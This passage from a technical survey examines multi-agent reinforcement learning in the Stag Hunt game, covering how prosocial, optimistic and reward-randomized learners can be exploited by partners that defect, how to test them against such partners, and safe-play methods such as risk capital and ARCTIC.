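- In Harvest, a young plant paid 1 point to whoever picked it, while a mature plant paid 2 points to both agents. Waiting for plants to mature was the risky, cooperative choice.
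- In Escalation, the agents earned 1 point each for every marked square they stepped on together. If one agent broke the streak, the other paid a penalty proportional to its length.

A fourth game, Escalation Pong, adapted Atari Pong so that each hit gave both players 1 point. When a player missed the ball, the other player received a penalty that grew with the length of the rally. The agents learned the game from screen pixels over 380,000 matches. Training on the grid games took 200,000 episodes for Markov Stag Hunt and Harvest and 500,000 for Escalation.

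Prosocial rewards improved coordination in all four games, but by different amounts. Having a single prosocial agent helped in Harvest, where agents acting at random often pick mature plants and so learn the benefit of waiting. It helped little in Markov Stag Hunt, where the stag usually caught one agent alone before the pair had learned to meet it together. After enough of these encounters, even a prosocial agent learned to avoid the stag. In a variant where the stag ran away, the agents never learned to hunt it, much as in Yasir and colleagues' versions with a wandering stag.

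Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge several drawbacks of prosocial agents. If part of the game is not a Stag Hunt, a prosocial agent may settle on an outcome that is bad for itself, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma its partner may exploit it. Counting the partner's reward can also make the learning signal noisier and slow training. They advise designers to keep the agent selfish if its partner does not adapt enough to learn to hunt stag. The experiments on sequences of moves do not test this case, because both agents always started with random policies and learned by playing each other.

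### Prosocial agents and a fixed hare player

With payoffs of 2, 0, 1 and 1 for R, S, T and P, weighting both players' payoffs equally lowers the threshold for hunting from 0.5 to 0.25. If the partner always takes hare, hunting is worth 0.5 to the prosocial agent (nothing for itself and half of its partner's 1 point), while taking hare is worth 1. An agent that keeps learning will therefore go back to hare.

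On Roman and colleagues' matrix, a weight of one third is enough to bring the threshold to zero. With equal weighting, hunting alone is worth 0.375 to the agent and joint hare hunting is worth 0.25, so the agent prefers to hunt alone even when it is certain its partner will take hare. Further learning reinforces this choice, so the agent loses 0.25 per round for as long as the game lasts.

Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest keeping the weight on the other player's reward at 0.5 or below, so that an agent sacrifices its own reward only when the players' total reward rises. This limit does not protect a hunter here, because hunting alone raises the total from 0.5 to 0.75 and all of the gain goes to the hare player. It might be safer to train with the prosocial reward until the agents hunt stag, and then return the weight to zero. If an agent kept learning after that, its losses would end once it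 had adapted to its partner's defection.

Guilt can have the same effect as a high prosocial weight. In *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) penalise an agent when its partner earns less than the agent thinks the partner expected. They prove that a strong enough penalty can make joint stag hunting the only pure-strategy equilibrium. Their proof requires the agent to prefer hunting stag alone to both players hunting hare, and this preference exposes it to exploitation by a partner that hunts hare.

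In one of their matrix experiments, R, S, T and P were 40, 0, 30 and 20, and the penalty was 200 times the partner's disappointment. Suppose the agent faces a hare player that expects it to hunt, and so expects to earn 30. If the agent took hare, it would earn 20 points, but its partner would earn 10 fewer than expected and the agent would be penalized 2,000. By this calculation, the agent would keep hunting alone as long as it believed its partner expected it to. In self-play, the same penalty helped pairs reach stag even when both started with a low probability of cooperating.

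### Optimistic learners

Optimistic methods train the agent on its own reward but give good outcomes more influence on learning. A lenient learner ignores many of the low payoffs it receives early in training, for example by updating only on the best of several attempts at an action. A hysteretic learner raises its estimate of an action quickly after a better payoff than expected and lowers it slowly after a worse one. Both methods stop the learner from abandoning stag because of its partner's early exploration.

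If a hysteretic learner raises its estimates ten times as fast as it lowers them, they settle as if the odds of its partner hunting stag were ten times their true value. With payoffs of 2, 0, 1 and 1, the learner then prefers stag once its partner hunts stag in about 9% of rounds. For a lenient learner that updates on the best of five attempts, the threshold is about 13%.

Against a fixed hare player, every attempt at stag gives a reward of 0, so an optimistic learner eventually stops hunting stag, although it takes longer. Suppose a learner values stag at 2 and hare at 1 when it meets a hare player. With a learning rate of 0.1 in both directions, its estimate for stag falls below 1 after 7 lone hunts. A hysteretic learner with a downward rate of 0.01 takes 69 hunts.

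Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, describe a similar effect as an attitude to risk. They study large populations whose members occasionally choose at random and who value an uncertain payoff X at (1/β) log E[exp(βX)]. A positive β gives more weight to high payoffs and a negative β to low ones. They prove that sufficiently risk-seeking populations settle on the equilibrium with the highest payoff, and sufficiently risk-averse ones on the maximin equilibrium.

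For payoffs of 2, 0, 1 and 1, their formula gives a threshold of 1/(1 + exp(β)), which is 0.27 at β = 1 and 0.73 at β = −1. The threshold never reaches zero, however large β becomes, because optimism cannot raise the value of a certain loss. An optimistic agent that keeps learning will therefore stop hunting stag with a hare player in any Stag Hunt, whereas a prosocial agent may never stop if T is above P. The optimistic agent loses this advantage if the designer freezes both agents while they are hunting stag.

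### Reward randomization

Tang and colleagues' reward randomization avoids the harsh game during the first part of training by training pairs of agents on randomly drawn rewards. It then picks the pair that scores highest in the original game and, if necessary, trains that pair further on the original rewards.

In a ten-round Stag Hunt where hunting stag alone scored −50, ordinary training led both agents to take hare, for a combined score of 20. The best pair trained in a modified version that gave 4 points for joint hunting and 0 for any other outcome, and it scored 74.76 out of a possible 80 in the original game. Hunting alone carried no penalty in the modified version, so the agents had no reason to learn caution. Against a partner who always took hare in the original game, an agent that hunted stag every round would score −500, while one that took hare would score 10.

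The same problem is clearer in the grid game Monster-Hunt. Catching the monster together gives each agent a reward of 5, an apple gives 2, and meeting the monster alone gives −2. Tang and colleagues took policies trained under several reward settings and evaluated them in the original game.

| Training rewards (joint catch, apple, monster alone) | Score in the original game |
|---|---|
| 5, 2, −2 (the original game) | 75.6 |
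| The original game, with both agents' rewards shared | 113.1 |
| 5, 0, 2 | 205.8 |
| 5, 0, 5 | 217.9 |
| The best pair after further training on the original rewards | 257.6 |

Both successful random settings rewarded agents for meeting the monster alone. Further training restored the penalty, but the partner had already learned to join the hunt, so the agents probably seldom incurred it. In Tang and colleagues' version of Escalation, the best policy came from a setting with no penalty for being abandoned by a partner. They considered further training unnecessary, so that policy was never trained with the loss that a defecting partner could cause.

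Reward randomization also produces useful training partners. Rewarding agents for choosing different actions produced a pair in which one agent hunted alone in every round, for a combined score of −470 in the original ten-round game. The procedure discards such pairs when selecting for the highest score, but the hare-taking agents it finds can supply the experience that self-play lacks. The adaptive agent that took hare in 6.4 of 10 rounds against a hare player learned from partners found this way.

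### Exploration and recent methods for reaching stag

Other recent methods change which starting points lead to stag by altering the learning updates. Shcherbinin and colleagues found that more starting points led to stag because their update includes a correction that anticipates the partner's learning. Without this correction, pairs did no better than with ordinary policy gradient. Strengthening it raised the share of starting points that led to stag to 63%. The benefit persisted when they switched the correction off partway through training, returning the agents to ordinary learning. In neural-network experiments on a cooperative cooking game, however, one run out of 25 accounted for most of the apparent gain.

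*Governing Strategic Dynamics* reports that three learning methods reached stag in all 30 runs on a matrix with a threshold of 0.5. It counts a run as successful if both players hunt stag with probability at least 0.9. A policy can meet this standard without reacting to defection.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that independent learners that never stop exploring select the equilibrium that best withstands their partners' mistakes. In its example, they settle on an equilibrium worth 3 when another is worth 4, and more data, a larger network or a better learning rate would not change this. It recommends leniency, hysteresis or optimistic starting estimates instead. Exploration matters most when S, the payoff for hunting stag alone, is very low. If S is −10, hare has the higher expected payoff even against a partner that hunts stag in 90% of rounds and takes hare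 in the other 10% only to explore.

Exploration can also promote cooperation. In Geng and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, defection sends the environment into a state where neither player can earn anything. Moderate exploration led every starting policy to cooperation, because it weakened strong preferences for defection and kept the environment productive more often. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* finds that in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a learning rate below 1 can enlarge the cooperative basin if agents are patient and explore rarely.

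In a harsh Stag Hunt, a designer may have to reduce exploration to get the agents to hunt stag at all. By Geng and colleagues' equation, this also makes the agents slower to abandon stag when a partner takes hare. The delay is inversely proportional to the exploration bonus η, so halving η doubles the number of rounds an agent hunts stag alone before it is as likely to take hare as stag.

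## Testing a trained agent against partners that defect

Self-play seldom includes partners that hunt hare, so a tester has to supply them. The tester also decides whether the agent can keep learning during the test, runs the games, and compares the agent's payoffs with its maximin value.

### Choosing the partners

Testing starts by pairing the agent with a copy of itself, to confirm that it hunts stag at all, and then with a copy trained separately from a different random seed. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) explains that agents trained together adapt to each other, so they may fail to cooperate even with agents that the same algorithm produced from another seed. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) measured this effect in Tag, a game in which two chasers must catch a runner. Ordinary learners scored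 much lower in cross-play than in training, and their scores varied more. Agents have little room to develop such partner-specific habits in a two-action matrix game, but in a grid hunt they must also agree on where and when to meet. Without the separately trained copy, a tester may blame defection for a loss that any unfamiliar partner would have caused.

A partner that always takes hare is the basic test of an agent's exposure to defection, and in a matrix game this partner needs no training. A partner that takes hare at random in a fixed share of rounds tests whether the agent overreacts. The tester should try shares both below and above the break-even point, which is 50% on Roman and colleagues' matrix. A reciprocator, which permanently stops hunting stag once the agent takes hare, reveals agents that protect themselves by defecting first.

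The last partner is a learning adversary, which trains against the frozen agent and receives the negative of the agent's payoff as its reward. Against an agent that always hunts stag, it will only rediscover hunting hare. It is more useful against an agent that reacts to its partner, because it can search for sequences of moves that mislead the agent. If it finds none, the agent may be safe or the adversary may have learned badly. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Melting Pot 2.0* when they trained agents to score as highly as possible against fixed opponents in a version of rock, paper, scissors. In five scenarios their first algorithm did no better than random play, while a second algorithm did well.

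Two fixed policies give reference scores for each partner. These are the expected totals for 100 rounds on Roman and colleagues' matrix:

| Partner | Learner always hunts stag | Learner always takes hare |
|---|---|---|
| Copy that hunts stag | 100 | 75 |
| Takes hare in 20% of rounds | 80 | 65 |
| Takes hare in 70% of rounds | 30 | 40 |
| Hare player | 0 | 25 |
| Reciprocator | 100 | 25.5 |
| Adversary trained against that policy | 0 | 25 |

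A good adaptive agent should score close to the higher figure in each of the first five rows, losing a few points while it finds out which partner it has.

### Freezing the agent and scoring the games

Freezing an agent keeps its network weights constant, but the agent can still react to its partner within a game if it has a recurrent layer, which carries information from one round to the next. The frozen test is the right one for an agent that will not learn after deployment.

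If the agent will keep learning after deployment, the tester should also run it with learning turned on and restore the original weights before each new partner. Otherwise, what the agent learned from a hare player will affect its next match. The tester should report the points lost before the agent adapts, because an average over many rounds hides them. On Roman and colleagues' matrix, an agent that hunts alone for 1,000 rounds and then switches to hare loses 250 points, but over 100,000 rounds it still averages 99% of the maximin value.

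In cross-play, every trained version of the agent plays with every partner. More games make the score for one policy more precise, but estimating how often training produces such a policy requires more training runs. The tester should therefore report the results for each training seed separately.

For each partner, the tester subtracts the agent's payoff from the maximin value. The largest difference is a lower bound on the safety shortfall, because an untested partner might reduce the agent's payoff further. The partner's payoff also belongs in the report because it shows what the partner gave up. If the payoff matrix is known, readers can often use the two players' totals to work out how often each cooperated.

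### The 2021 tournament

Roman and colleagues trained their agents with A3C, an actor-critic method that gathers experience from many parallel copies of the game. Each agent had two layers of 32 units and a recurrent layer, which could have let it react to earlier rounds. They trained every agent with three random seeds and averaged the scores over 300 games of 100 rounds.

Besides the unmodified learner and the adversary, the tournament included an agent trained with cooperation-promoting beliefs, which acts as though cooperating now will make its partner more cooperative later. Roman and colleagues trained it with a partner that received both players' rewards while the agent's record of cooperation stayed above a threshold, and only its own reward otherwise. They then tested the agent in the ordinary game. The table gives all three agents' results in this game and in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

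| Game | Agent | Score with own copy | Score against adversary | Adversary's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Unmodified learner | 99.53 | 0.13 | 74.84 |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperation-promoting beliefs | 98.66 | 0.34 | 74.43 |
| Stag Hunt | Adversary | 25.02 | 25.02 | 25.02 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Unmodified learner | 25.01 | 25.00 | 25.01 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperation-promoting beliefs | 55.21 | 9.89 | 70.34 |
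| Prisoner's Dilemma | Adversary | 25.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 |

The maximin value is 25 in both games. In the Stag Hunt, the unmodified learner and the adversary each gave up about 25 points, the learner by not taking hare and the adversary by not hunting stag. Training with cooperation-promoting beliefs made almost no difference, as that agent took hare in just over 1% of rounds against the adversary. Two adversaries playing each other earned 25.02 each, so an agent that takes hare earns about three times as much with an unguarded stag hunter as with another agent that takes hare.

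In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the unmodified learner defected against everyone, so it was safe but scored only 25 points even with its own copy. The agent with cooperation-promoting beliefs scored about 15 points below its guarantee against the adversary. Each act of cooperation in this game lowers a player's payoff by 0.25 and raises its partner's by 0.75, so the scores imply that this agent cooperated in about 60% of rounds with both its own copy and the adversary. It was no more responsive to defection than the stag hunters were, and lost less only because it cooperated less.

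A tester can expose a cooperative agent's weakness in the Prisoner's Dilemma by pairing it with an unmodified, self-interested learner, but in the Stag Hunt that learner will probably cooperate, so the tester has to build a partner that plays hare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the unmodified learner scored 70.29 against the cooperative agent and left it with 9.91, almost the same result as the adversary's. The same pairing gave both agents over 99 points in the Stag Hunt.

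These results come from one small matrix and only three seeds, and they may not carry over to games with a larger penalty for hunting alone. No payoff in the matrix is negative, so if the seeds had equal weight, an average of 0.13 means that none averaged more than 0.39. All three runs must therefore have produced an unguarded policy. But even if only 37% of training runs produced one, three out of three would do so 5% of the time.

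The adversary took hare in nearly every round, and no partner in the tournament varied its defections. No partner could have pushed the unmodified learner's score much below 0.13, but a less predictable one might be a harder test for guarded agents such as ARCTIC, which scored 24.85 against this adversary.

### The Stag Hunt in Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents Melting Pot, a public set of multi-agent tests with a wider range of partners. Designers may train their agents in a game as much as they like, but the test pairs those agents with partners they have never played with, and no agent learns during the test.

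In "Stag Hunt in the matrix", eight players move around a map and collect resources that stand for stag or hare. When one player fires a beam at another, both receive rewards that depend on what each has collected. For example, a player holding three stag resources and one hare resource counts as hunting stag with probability 0.75. The payoffs R, S, T and P are 4, 0, 2 and 2, twice those of Peysakhovich and Lerer's game with S = 0.

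The 2021 version has three scenarios with unfamiliar partners. In two of them, one test agent joins seven players, which mostly hunt stag in one scenario and mostly take hare in the other. In the third, two test agents join six "grim reciprocators", which hunt stag until a partner takes hare and then take hare until the episode ends. The score is the average total reward of the test agents only.

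Leibo and colleagues tested two general-purpose learning algorithms, A3C and V-MPO, and a third, OPRE, that was designed for games with several agents. Each had a selfish version and a prosocial version that shared rewards among the players during training. For comparison, they also trained an agent directly in each scenario and included one that acted at random.

| Agent | With training partners | Among stag players | Among hare players | Among grim reciprocators |
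|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, selfish | 29.8 | 34.2 | 28.6 | 39.3 |
| A3C, prosocial | 26.0 | 20.9 | 6.6 | 24.0 |
| OPRE, selfish | 29.5 | 34.1 | 26.4 | 40.4 |
| OPRE, prosocial | 41.6 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 27.7 |
| V-MPO, selfish | 26.8 | 29.8 | 20.8 | 33.0 |
| V-MPO, prosocial | 25.4 | 18.1 | 3.7 | 25.7 |
| Trained in the scenario | – | 65.9 | 54.4 | 53.8 |
| Random | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.0 |

Of the six learners, prosocial OPRE scored highest with its training partners and lowest with hare players, where it barely beat random play. All three prosocial agents scored below 7 with hare players, while the selfish agents scored between 20.8 and 28.6. The 2021 tournament showed the same pattern in a much simpler game with different algorithms.

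Hunting alone does not fully explain prosocial OPRE's poor results, because it also did badly among stag players, scoring 16.4 where selfish A3C scored 34.2. It may have relied on habits it shared with its training partners, or run short of stag resources when seven others were collecting them too. The scores also depend on how quickly an agent finds partners. Hare yields 2 per encounter, so the agent trained among hare players must have had about 27 encounters to earn 54.4. Selfish A3C earned about half as much, either because it met fewer partners or because it carried a mixture of resources. The game has no fixed number of rounds, so the tester cannot multiply P by its length to get a maximin value. The nearest substitute is the score of an agent trained in the scenario.

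Melting Pot 2.0 has eight scenarios for the eight-player game and ten for a new two-player version. In the eight-player game, the new partners include three hare players who join five test agents, reciprocators that tolerate one or two defections, and a mix of stag and hare players from which the test agents can choose their partners. The two-player version adds tit-for-tat partners, some of which occasionally take hare by mistake, and a partner that hunts stag for a while and then switches permanently to hare. The switching partner is perhaps the best single test of a cooperative learner, because the agent has to stop hunting stag with a partner that had been reliable.

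Players in the 2.0 version start each encounter with one resource of each type, which reduces the loss from hunting stag alone. Suppose the learner collects five stag resources and its partner collects five hare resources. The learner then hunts stag with probability 6/7 and its partner with probability 1/7, so the learner earns 0.78. It would have earned 1.80 if it had collected five hare resources instead. Its loss is therefore about 1.02, compared with 2 for a lone stag hunter in the payoff matrix.

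Agapiou and colleagues retested the three algorithms, training each one three times for a billion steps. This time the prosocial versions scored higher than the selfish ones on the Stag Hunt, although selfish agents did better across the whole suite. The prosocial agents had not necessarily become safer, because the published comparison averages over scenarios, and only one of the eight scenarios in the eight-player game puts a lone test agent among hare players. The algorithms and their settings had also changed since 2021.

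Later research gives less detail about the partners. *RPM* (2022) introduced a method that stores policies of different skill levels during training and uses them as partners, and tested it on one scenario from each of six Melting Pot games. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared RPM with a new method, MRDG, which adjusts its policy network to other agents' observed behaviour. On one Stag Hunt scenario, MRDG scored 14.6 and RPM 13.7, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 2.2 over four seeds, so the difference may be due to chance. Two older methods for working with unfamiliar teammates scored 2.6 and 2.4. Removing MRDG's pool of varied training partners cut its score to 7.9, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that agents learn to adapt by training with varied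 partners.

Wang and colleagues do not say which partners the scenario used, so their scores cannot show how exploitable each agent was. The researchers suggest that the two weakest methods settled on mutual defection. But an agent that always plays hare earns 2 per encounter, so a total of 2.4 would mean it had little more than one encounter per episode. An agent that hunted stag while its partners played hare would explain the score at least as well.

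*Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) reports its results more usefully, comparing two training methods separately for each of four types of partner with fixed policies. One method had the higher average with all four types, and the difference was statistically significant for three. In the paper's grid version of the Stag Hunt, two adjacent agents must act together to catch a stag, and the team loses points if an attempt fails. Because the whole team shares the penalty, the test does not measure how much a lone hunter loses compared with its partner.

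### How a test can mislead

An average over partners can hide a complete failure with one of them. In Roman and colleagues' tournament, the unmodified learner scored 99.53 with its own copy, 99.78 with the cooperation-promoting agent and 0.13 against the adversary, an average of 66.5. Adding seven more stag hunters to the test would raise the average to about 90 without changing the learner. *PopGen* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting the score with the worst unfamiliar partner beside the average. In two of its cooperative games, agents trained by self-play scored zero with their worst partner. Another remedy is to group the scenarios by what they require of an agent. *Beyond the high score* (2025) does this for 26 entries to a Melting Pot contest, marking which of 16 demands each of 51 scenarios includes.

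Expressing scores as a fraction of self-play scores favours agents that never cooperate. Suppose the partner takes hare in 30% of rounds under Melting Pot's payoffs. A stag hunter earns 2.8 per round, or 70% of the 4 it earns when paired with a copy of itself. An agent that always takes hare looks more robust because it keeps 100% of its self-play score, but it earns only 2 per round.

Melting Pot's normalised scores can also mislead. They usually place an agent on a scale from random play to an agent trained in the scenario. On the matrix with S at −10, random play earns −4.5 per round against a hare player, and the best possible payoff is 1. An agent that still hunts stag in 10% of rounds earns −0.1, well below its maximin value, yet its score on a scale between those two payoffs is 0.8. Agapiou and colleagues warn of a similar distortion in the game Coins, where random play scored so badly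 that every trained agent looked good although none had learned to cooperate.

The cooperation rate is a poor measure of success when some partners defect. Suppose half the partners always hunt stag and half always take hare, with Roman and colleagues' payoffs. An agent that hunts stag with the stag hunters and takes hare with the hare players averages 0.625 per round. An agent that does the reverse also cooperates in 50% of rounds but averages 0.375, the worst possible result. An agent that always hunts stag and one that always takes hare both average 0.5, although their cooperation rates are 100% and 0%.

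An agent that is nearly safe against one kind of defector can be badly exposed to another. With Melting Pot's payoffs, a player can guarantee 200 points over 100 rounds by always taking hare. Tit-for-tat earns 198 against a hare player, because it loses only the first round. But against a partner that alternates between hare and stag, starting with hare, it always responds one round too late, so it hunts stag alone in 50 rounds, takes hare in the other 50 and finishes with 100 points. On Roman and colleagues' matrix, tit-for-tat earns 37.5 points against the same partner, more than the guaranteed 25, because taking hare there earns 0.75 when the partner hunts stag.

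## Limiting the loss: safe play and risk capital

On Roman and colleagues' matrix, an agent that always takes hare never falls below its maximin value, but over 100 rounds with a steady stag hunter it earns only 75 of the 100 points it could have earned. Safe-play methods try to avoid both kinds of loss. They start the agent with a limit on how much it may lose and raise that limit as it wins more than it could have guaranteed itself.

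### The standard for a defence

Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, set three requirements for an agent that learns while it plays a known game repeatedly:

- Targeted optimality: against a chosen class of opponents, the agent's average payoff comes close to that of the best response.
- Compatibility: with its own copy, the agent earns close to what it would in an equilibrium that no other equilibrium payoff-dominates.
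- Safety: against any opponent at all, the agent's average payoff falls at most slightly below the maximin value.

The agent must meet all three requirements with high probability after a limited number of rounds. In Roman and colleagues' matrix, compatibility means earning about 1 point per round with a copy, and safety means earning at least about 0.25 with anyone. Suppose the target class is every partner that hunts stag with a fixed probability. The unmodified learner from the tournament then meets only the compatibility requirement, because it keeps hunting stag with a partner that plays hare. An agent that always takes hare meets only the safety requirement.

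*A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2007) made compatibility stricter. Two copies of an algorithm must reach an outcome that no other outcome of the game payoff-dominates, whether or not it is an equilibrium of a single round. This rules out mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma but changes nothing in the Stag Hunt, where joint stag hunting already meets both versions.

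These requirements concern long-run averages, so an agent can meet them and still lose a lot early on. Powers and Shoham's own algorithm opens with the strategy that would earn the most if the partner responded in its own interest, which in the Stag Hunt means hunting stag every round. It then keeps that strategy or switches to a best response, depending on what the partner did, and plays its maximin strategy for a while whenever its average drops too low. If the opening lasted 100 rounds, the agent could lose 25 points against a hare player, and its average would not return to within 0.01 of the maximin value until round 2,500. Powers and Shoham tested the algorithm on a large collection of games but scored only the last 20,000 of 200,000 rounds, which excludes losses from the opening.

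The 2007 criterion also does not penalise early mistakes that an agent cannot undo. Powers and colleagues give the example of two partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, one that cooperates until the agent first defects and another that cooperates until the agent first cooperates. No agent can do as well as possible with both, so the criterion covers only what an agent can still achieve after an initial period of exploration. If a defence begins by taking hare, and its partner is a reciprocator that then stops hunting stag permanently, the defence earns at most 25.5 points over 100 rounds instead of 100. The criterion does not penalise this loss.

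### Epsilon-safe play and winnings as a budget

A strategy is epsilon-safe if its expected payoff is at least v − ε against every opponent, where v is the maximin value. In a single round of the Stag Hunt, an agent that hunts stag with probability p earns P − p(P − S) against a hare player. It is therefore epsilon-safe only if

p ≤ ε / (P − S).

An ε-safe best response is the ε-safe strategy that earns the most against a model of the partner. In the Stag Hunt, the agent hunts stag with the highest probability allowed if the model's probability that the partner will hunt stag is above the threshold belief, and otherwise takes hare. On Roman and colleagues' matrix, an ε of 0.01 allows the agent to hunt stag 4% of the time.

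Using the same ε in every round gives poor results. With ε set to 0.01, the agent could lose one point to a hare player over 100 rounds, yet it would earn only 76 points with a steady stag hunter. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) presents a rule called "Risk What You've Won in Expectation", which changes ε with the agent's results. The agent plays an epsilon-safe best response with ε set to its current risk capital. After each round, it adds its expected payoff to the capital and subtracts v.

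The agent never stakes more than its capital, so its capital never falls below zero. After n rounds, the capital equals the starting capital plus the total expected payoff minus nv. The total expected payoff is therefore at least nv minus the starting capital, whatever the opponent does. An agent that starts with no capital is fully safe, and one that starts with 0.25 can expect to lose at most 0.25 points, however long the game lasts.

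The words "in expectation" matter because the agent chooses at random. Suppose it has a capital of 0.1 on Roman and colleagues' matrix and faces a hare player. It can hunt stag with probability 0.4, for an expected loss of 0.1. The rule deducts 0.1 whichever action the agent takes, and the agent takes hare from then on. If the agent deducted only actual losses, it would keep its full capital in the 60% of cases where it took hare, and would then try again. It would eventually hunt stag alone, so its expected loss would be 0.25 instead of 0.1.

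*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes Ganzfried and Sandholm's setting as repeated zero-sum play, but the safety argument carries over to the Stag Hunt because it uses only the agent's own payoffs. Some related methods do not carry over. The restricted Nash response, for example, assumes that the opponent follows a model with some probability and otherwise plays a best response to the agent. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) explains that in two-player zero-sum games this is equivalent to an ε-safe best response for some ε. In a Stag Hunt, however, a partner's best response to a stag hunter is to join the hunt, so preparing for that partner gives no protection against a hare player. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* also measures the downside of each candidate strategy against an opponent's best response. Using either method in a Stag Hunt would require replacing the best-responding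 opponent with an adversary that minimizes the agent's payoff.

Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, designed a method for games that are not zero-sum. Their agent accounts for how confident it is in a prediction of its partner's play and uses a safety margin to control how much it risks if the prediction is wrong.

### How ARCTIC works

Roman and colleagues applied the budget rule to cooperation in the ARCTIC algorithm (Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation). The agent's choices depend on its belief about its partner, and its risk capital determines how optimistic that belief is.

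The agent's belief about its partner has two parts. The adversarial belief is that the partner will do whatever lowers the agent's payoff the most. In the Stag Hunt, this means always taking hare, and the agent's best response is to take hare too. The cooperation-promoting belief is that if the agent hunts stag with at least some probability x, the partner will be at least as cooperative in later rounds as before, and otherwise no more cooperative. The algorithm assumes that the partner cooperates fully in the first case and not at all in the second.

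ARCTIC combines the two as (1 − ε) × adversarial belief + ε × cooperation-promoting belief, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Set ε to the starting capital, normally 0, and v to the maximin value.
2. Form the combined belief and play a best response to it.
3. Add the expected payoff from the round to ε, subtract v, and cap the result at 1.
4. Return to step 2 for the next round.

If payoffs span more than one unit, the agent divides the change in step 3 by the range. Suppose an agent with no capital meets a steady stag hunter on Roman and colleagues' matrix. It takes hare in the first round and earns 0.75, so its capital rises to 0.5. That is enough to cover the losses from two lone hunts, so the agent can safely hunt stag in the second round. If its partner also hunts stag, the capital rises again. If its partner takes hare, the capital falls by 0.25, and after two such losses the agent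 goes back to hare.

Roman and colleagues argue for safety by comparing the agent's expected payoff under the combined belief with its payoff against an adversary. Taking hare earns at least v under any belief, so the best response to the combined belief must have an expected payoff of at least v. The combined belief puts a weight of only ε on anything other than the adversarial belief. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the agent's payoff against a real adversary is therefore at most ε lower than its expected payoff under the combined belief.

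This works for a single round, but ARCTIC's cooperation-promoting belief concerns the rest of the game, where payoffs add up. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Roman and colleagues use, total payoffs range over about 10 points, so the same argument allows a loss of 10ε. Under their condition for cooperation, an agent that must hunt stag with certainty to win its partner over will do so at the start of a 100-round game once its capital reaches about 0.03, although it loses 0.25 if it hunts alone. Its capital can therefore become negative, but by no more than one lone-hunter loss, because the agent takes hare while its capital is below zero. A designer who wants the exact guarantee can limit the probability of hunting stag to the capital divided by P − S, as in Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule.

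### How quickly cooperation can grow

Even a small starting capital may lead to a lot of cooperation, because each gain pays for a larger risk later. Roman and colleagues calculate how fast this can happen. Let αₜ be the probability that the agent hunts stag in round t. They assume that the partner responds to the agent's cooperation in the previous round, so that the agent's expected payoff in round t is v + dαₜ₋₁, where d is a constant. If the agent always risks as much as its budget allows, then

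αₜ = αₜ₋₁ + Cαₜ₋₂, where C = d / (P − S).

In the long run, this probability grows each round by a factor of

Φ = (1 + √(1 + 4C)) / 2.

On their matrix, P − S is 0.25. A reasonable value for d is 0.5, because the payoff for hare is T − P = 0.5 higher when the partner hunts stag. This gives C = 2 and Φ = 2, so the probability doubles each round. Roman and colleagues' formula gives about 7 rounds for a starting capital of 0.01, since 0.01 × 2⁷ = 1.28. From that point the agent hunts stag in every round, so the total payoff it loses through early caution doesn't depend on how long the game lasts.

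The printed proof mistakenly sets the first probability to ε. Its budget formula gives ε/(P − S), so a capital of 0.01 lets the agent hunt stag with probability 0.04, not 0.01. With this correction, five doublings are enough to reach certainty. But the probability doesn't double in every early round, because the partner first responds in round 2 and the agent can't use what it wins until round 3. A round-by-round calculation shows that the agent first hunts stag with certainty in round 7, so the original estimate is about right.

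| Probability of hunting stag in round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed formula | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Corrected start, round by round | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, deducting the cost of lone hunts | 0.04 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |

The last row also accounts for what the agent loses by hunting stag before its partner does, which the assumed payoff, v + dαₜ₋₁, leaves out. An agent that stakes its whole capital in round 1 has nothing left in round 2 and must wait for its partner's response. Its probability of hunting stag then doubles every two rounds, and it is certain to hunt stag from round 13 onwards. This delay is still short in a game of 100 rounds or more.

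A more serious problem is that the partner has to see the agent's probability of hunting stag. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that their cooperation-promoting belief assumes this, but most partners see only actions. Suppose the partner takes hare until it sees the agent hunt stag. Until then, a capital of 0.01 allows the agent an average of 0.04 lone hunts, however it spreads them out. The chance that the agent never hunts stag and both players take hare for the whole game is therefore at least 96%. If two copies of the agent play each other, each starting with 0.01, the chance that both always take hare is at least 92%.

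On this matrix, a starting capital of 0.25 avoids the problem because it is enough for the agent to hunt stag once with certainty. Two copies that start with this capital both hunt stag in round 1 and can keep doing so. If only one of them has it, that agent hunts stag alone in round 1, its partner hunts stag alone in round 2, and they hunt together from round 3. The agent's expected loss from starting with this capital is at most 0.25 points, or 1% of the 25 points it could guarantee itself over 100 rounds.

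### ARCTIC's scores in the Stag Hunt

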